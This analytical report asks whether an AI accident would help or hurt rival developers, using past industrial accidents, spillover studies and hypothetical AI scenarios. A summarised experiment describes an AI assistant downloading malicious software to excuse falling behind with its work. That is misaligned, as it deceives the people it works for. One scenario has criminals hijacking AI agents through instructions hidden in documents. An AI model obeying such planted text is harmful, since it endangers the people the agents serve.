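Whether rivals are hurt or helped depends on six conditions that differ from accident to accident: what people blame, how many people die, how similar the rivals' products are, whether regulators restrict one firm or all of them, whether customers can switch quickly, and how candid the firm that had the accident is.

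| Accident | Deaths | Main blame | Rivals' products | Who faced restrictions | Quick switching? | Accident firm's candour | Result for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0 | Operators, training and design | Similar reactors | Whole industry | No, fixed territories | Confused early statements | New licences stopped for about a year; more safety work |
| Tylenol, 1982 | 7 | A poisoner | Same open packaging | Whole industry | Yes | High | Early sales gain, then new packaging rules |
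| Gelsinger, 1999 | 1 | Penn and its method | Few used the same method | Penn and two similar trials | Nothing on sale | Low | Most trials continued, with more paperwork |
| Vioxx, 2004 | Disputed, possibly thousands | The drug, then its class | Pfizer's worked the same way | Whole class | Yes | Disputed | Pfizer gained briefly, then lost sales; older painkillers gained |
| Juno, 2016 | 5 | Juno's therapy | Very similar | Juno | Nothing on sale | Disclosed deaths, but first explanation failed | Kite's shares dipped; its approval went ahead |
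| Uber, 2018 | 1 | Uber's software and staffing | Same purpose, different software | Mainly Uber | Hardly any paying riders | Cooperated with investigators | Waymo and Cruise kept testing; some others paused |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | One model's software | Different design | Mainly Boeing | No, Airbus was full | Low | Airbus's shares rose a lot, its deliveries little |
| Cruise, 2023 | 0 | Cruise's software and false report | Similar service | Cruise | In two cities | Low | Waymo kept growing |
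| Intellia, 2025 | 1 | The treatment | Some used the same editing tool | Intellia | Nothing on sale | High | A close rival's shares fell 10%; no clear lasting delay |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 0 | OpenAI's test environment | Similar agents and tests | No ban; California sued OpenAI | Yes, for most users | High | No visible shift in sales; Anthropic found similar incidents |

A rival is in most danger when its product shares the part that failed. In *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, Wang and Laufer (2025) say that one company's crisis spreads to another only if people connect the two and see the failure as a symptom of a wider problem. They illustrate this framework with examples but don't test it, and one example is doubtful. They blame Cruise's crash for broader distrust of self-driving cars, but national surveys found no rise in fear after the crash.

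The number of deaths alone is a poor predictor of whether an accident hurts rivals. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody but stopped new licences across the industry, while the deadly 737 MAX crashes did not worry Airbus's customers. More deaths keep an accident in the news and put pressure on politicians, so they probably increase the harm to rivals that share the fault.

Being open about an accident can hurt rivals in the short run. Cruise's false report kept the blame on Cruise, whereas OpenAI's quick disclosure of its break-in led Anthropic to discover similar incidents of its own. But Anthropic could then fix the fault before it did more damage.

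Ten accidents are too few to show how much each condition matters. The conditions also overlap, since regulators tend to restrict a whole class of products when they think all the products in it share a fault. Recalls of ordinary goods are much more common than fatal accidents, so researchers can compare many rivals.

### What happens to rivals after car and toy recalls?

In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media* (2016), Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis studied online complaints about 48 car models made by Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler. They followed more than 1,000 websites for 18 months, according to the University of Washington. After a Toyota recall, people also complained more about Honda and Nissan cars, which had not been recalled. Complaints about Chrysler fell and its sales rose, at least temporarily.

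Complaints spread more strongly from a dominant brand to a smaller one than the other way round. They cost the innocent makers an average of $7.3 million in market value over six days, a tiny loss for companies worth billions. The effect on sales was more serious, as a 1% rise in concerns about a rival's model cost a maker $3.8 million a month in revenue, according to the American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*.

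Chrysler was the only maker in the study from outside Japan, so its gain is weak evidence that recalls help makers from other countries. But among 124 car models sold in the United States between 2006 and 2015, a model sold better when other makers from its own country had more recalls. In 2010, for example, sales of the Toyota Camry fell by 20% and the Honda Accord, also Japanese, outsold it. People may complain about all Japanese cars and still buy one, because the cars most similar to a recalled car draw the most suspicion but are also the best replacements for it.

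Carmakers seem aware of the danger. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues, in *How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending*, examined 62 models that competed with a Volkswagen saloon recalled in China in October 2014. The competitors halved their advertising over the next 15 weeks. They spent 25% more on advertising their prices but 71% less on advertising their quality, apparently to avoid a comparison with the recalled car.

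Fang and colleagues also estimate that the competitors' sales rose by 35.3% on average. Customers leaving Volkswagen can hardly explain such a rise. If all 62 competing models and the recalled one had sold equally well, the competitors' gain would have been 62 × 0.353, or about 22 times the recalled model's entire sales. The percentage could be right if the models with the biggest increases sold few cars. Chinese car sales also tend to climb towards the end of the year, and the researchers' before-and-after comparison may not have fully removed this seasonal rise.

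General Motors was less cautious in 2010, when it offered Toyota owners incentives to switch after Toyota recalled cars with sticking accelerator pedals. Some of the brands it was promoting used the same pedal.

Toys are a clearer case of contagion. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) studied American toy sales after a wave of recalls in 2007, mostly of Chinese-made toys containing too much lead. That Christmas, sales of infant and preschool toys fell by about a quarter even at companies that had recalled nothing. When a company recalled one type of toy, sales of its other types did not fall disproportionately. Parents seem to have worried more about the kind of toy than about the company, which makes sense when many companies buy from the same country and buyers can't see lead in paint.

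A 2003 recall of an ordinary food, Land O'Lakes butter, did much less damage. Mackalski and Belisle found in *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall* that it briefly hurt the company's related products and supermarkets' own brands, but not competing brands. Shoppers may not know who makes a supermarket's butter, so they can't rule out that it comes from the same factory.

### Do people judge every AI by one AI's failure?

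AI developers may be more exposed to contagion than car makers. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, comparing how people respond to mistakes by algorithms and by humans. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such mistakes in Kentucky.

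The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The difference was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the difference could partly reflect a lower opinion of algorithms to begin with. But it remained in a later experiment in which Longoni and colleagues gave everyone the same overall error rate.

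They favour the explanation that people think algorithms are all much alike. When they told participants that different places used different algorithms, the rating for another algorithm dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person. The difference also disappeared when a human oversaw the algorithm. An AI developer could therefore protect itself from a rival's accident by explaining how its own system differs, if it does.

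In another experiment, participants who read about a failure by a company's brand rated another brand's chance of failing at 4.21, compared with 5.14 for another algorithm. If this carries over to competing chatbots, one developer's failure would damage its rivals' reputations more than a car maker's recall damages those of other car makers.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether deliberate wrongdoing by one assistant affects how people judge others of its kind. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally. They gave higher ratings than people who had read about harmless behaviour, both for chatbots (3.93 against 2.74) and for human assistants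 (3.49 against 2.67). The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

A second experiment gave the assistant a name and asked participants about "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". The wrongdoing raised the immorality rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans stayed at about 4.1. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but participants still rated humans as more immoral than AIs, and people know too many other humans for one bad assistant to change their view of humans in general.

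In four experiments, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that errors by AI lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than human errors lowered their opinion of other people. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, they attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from mistakes. Developers might weaken the effect by visibly correcting their models.

De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that people blame a company more for a failure if it has overstated what its AI can do.

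All these experiments measured opinions, mostly right after people read a short story, and people may act differently later. Fortune (2016) reported on a survey of more than 1,500 Americans taken about two weeks after news broke of a fatal crash in a Tesla using Autopilot. Interest in self-driving cars had dropped by only about three percentage points from six weeks earlier.

People who have experienced an AI failure may also be more forgiving than people who have only read about one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 365 ratings of types of AI agent failure. Participants who had experienced a failure considered it less serious, and were more willing to give an agent work again, than those who had not. But enthusiastic users meet more failures because they use agents more, so experience may not be what made them forgiving. These were also everyday failures, and nobody should expect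 the same tolerance after a death.

### How similar are the leading AI models?

Frontier AI developers build their models in much the same way, by pretraining a very large network and then improving it with reinforcement learning. They also hire from one another and use similar tests. But similar accidents can have different causes, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026, and may need different fixes.

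Some developers may also have trained on a competitor's answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. The allegations are contested, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data in its newest model, according to Taboga's (2026) study of how financial markets reacted to the releases of DeepSeek R1 and a later Chinese model.

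A model trained this way could copy its teacher's mistakes, and could also have faults its teacher lacks. Taboga explains that a copied model learns what the teacher did in situations the teacher reached. When the copy makes an error of its own, it ends up in a situation the teacher never reached and has no example of how to recover. With a 1% chance of such an error at each step, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

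Hidden traits are less likely to spread between leading developers' models. Researchers have shown that one model can pick up another's habits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if both come from the same base model, according to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. OpenAI and Anthropic each train their own base models. The risk is greater for the many firms that build products on one developer's model.

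Frontier models have more in common with each other than a Boeing and an Airbus do, but probably less than the painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex. Developers keep most details of their training secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which differences between models matter. This makes the developers' collective reputation more important than that of aircraft makers, whose customers employ engineers to check such differences.

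### Could rivals take the accident firm's customers?

Someone who uses a chatbot for advice or homework can switch to another in minutes, as many did when OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract. Switching is harder for a company whose software, passwords and tests depend on one supplier. But Taboga describes a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

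Developers who buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, switch readily. Between January and July 2026, the share of its traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% to 23%. Traffic to those models still almost tripled because total use grew so fast. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so a bank or hospital would probably switch more slowly.

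Rivals also need enough computing power to serve new customers. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came third on a widely used index of model performance. Within days, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. Suppose the firm that had the accident provides 40% of the industry's AI services and loses half of that to rivals. The rivals would need enough computing power to provide a third more services than before.

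Chips are easier to reassign than Airbus's factories. Cloud companies own many of the chips that AI developers use, and could rent a rival the ones left idle after an accident, if contracts and software allowed it. A rival could also move chips from its own research to serving customers. The accident would then increase the rival's sales but delay its next model.

### Who could order AI developers to stop?

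California could stop Cruise by suspending its permits, but no American agency licenses frontier AI models. Officials can sue one developer, as California has sued OpenAI, or stop buying from it, but neither step immediately removes its models from the market.

After a serious accident, the United States might therefore do little at first and later pass a law that covers every developer. A licensing regulator would add delays but could also reassure people that the remaining products were safe to use. Rivals might feel the lack of that reassurance most when they were not at fault.

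During an American pause, customers in the United States could also keep using Chinese models on American computers unless a new law prevented it. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. By August 2026, no general ban on Chinese AI applied to private companies, and Congress had not passed even a proposal to keep AI from China and other "foreign adversaries" out of federal agencies.

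Chinese developers might then gain customers even if people had lost some trust in AI. But China could impose a pause of its own, and developers may earn nothing when other firms run their open-weight models.

The following hypothetical accidents differ mainly in what people would blame.

### A few deaths from one product's defect

Suppose an AI agent that orders medicines in hospitals starts confusing two units of measurement after an update, and six patients die. The developer withdraws the product and publishes the cause. Investigators try the same orders on competing agents and get the correct doses.

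Rivals would probably lose few sales, and those with a similar hospital product would probably gain some. This is the firmest of the three predictions, because the leading rivals were able to continue after the accidents at Uber, Cruise and Boeing. ChatGPT also kept growing after the suicide lawsuits, which suggests that six deaths in hospitals would not drive many people away from chatbots in general.

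The gain could take months to appear, since hospitals test software before they buy it. It would be too small to see in the share price of a company as large as Alphabet. The value of a start-up that sold only hospital agents might rise or fall noticeably, depending on how soon investigators cleared its product.

Rivals would lose a few days or weeks checking for the same error, with little effect on the training of their next general models. If hospitals demanded evidence of safe prescribing, rivals might also spend more on safety, much as scanner makers did when hospitals demanded lower radiation doses.

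New rules for medical AI would be likely but probably narrow, like the chatbot laws in New York and California. The whole prediction would change if investigators found the same error in a competing agent. Rivals should therefore check their own agents before they advertise, or they could repeat GM's mistake with the accelerator pedal.

### Many deaths from a fault in every model

Now suppose criminals learn to take control of AI agents by hiding instructions in ordinary documents. They use the method against agents that operate a chemical plant, and 300 people die. The plant uses one developer's model, but within a week researchers get the method to work on every other leading model, including the Chinese ones.

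In that first week rivals might gain customers, as Pfizer did right after Merck withdrew Vioxx. The rivals would then probably lose sales wherever agents control dangerous equipment. How much they lost would depend on what customers could use instead. Plant owners could return to human operators and conventional software, much as doctors returned to older painkillers after Vioxx. An office that uses AI to summarise reports would have less reason to stop using it.

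We can predict with fair confidence that rivals would lose business in the affected uses. Their market value would probably fall too, though share prices would be a poor measure of the long-term damage. The experiments on AI failures support this prediction. In this case people would be right to think that the models were alike, so developers could not restore trust by advertising their differences.

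A fatal accident would very likely lead to rules for every developer, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators and thalidomide did for drug makers. It is much less certain when those rules would arrive and whether they would slow the training of new models. For example, a government could ban AI agents from chemical plants but still let developers train more capable ones.

Many developers would probably continue training unless someone stopped them, just as most drug developers in Krieger's study carried on after a close competitor's failure. In Tan's model of an AI race, bad news about everyone's safety has little effect on when developers deploy.

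Developers would almost certainly work harder on this particular fault, because they could not win back industrial customers without fixing it. Their success would depend on whether engineers already had a method to use, as the scanner makers did. Updating open-weight models would also be difficult, since their developers can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded.

Every developer would have reason to police the others. Developers might create a body like the nuclear operators' INPO, but it would probably achieve much less than INPO without a regulator and an insurer backing it.

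### A mass-casualty event of disputed cause

Finally, suppose an engineered virus kills 50,000 people. Police find that the suspects asked two American chatbots for help and also ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers. The American companies have records of the conversations, but the suspects erased everything on their computers. Some biologists think the AI was essential, while others think the suspects could have learned the same things from textbooks.

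Customers would have no obvious firm to leave, so no developer could expect to gain much from customers switching. This is the firmest part of a weak prediction, but even it could be wrong at first, because people might suspect one company before the evidence was available, as they did the DC-10's maker in 1979.

AI companies' market value would probably fall immediately, but the whole stock market would too, so an event study could not separate fear of AI from fear of the virus. People might also use AI more during the epidemic, to work from home or look for treatments, so sales could rise even while trust fell.

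Governments might stop the training of new models, or they might pay developers to train better ones that could design vaccines. The dispute over Covid-19's origin led to few restrictions on risky virus research, but 50,000 deaths would give politicians who already wanted to halt AI development a powerful argument. No accident in the other industries is similar enough to show which response governments would choose.

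If the United States did impose a pause, the effect on the race would depend heavily on whether China joined. A joint pause could slow every leading developer. An American pause alone would delay the American companies and give Moonshot, DeepSeek and others time to catch up, whether or not their models had helped the suspects.

Developers would probably add stronger safeguards against biological misuse, partly to protect themselves in court. They might also disclose less, because each would hope that investigators blamed another company's model. With less disclosure, rivals could learn little from the event, and a similar attack might still work.
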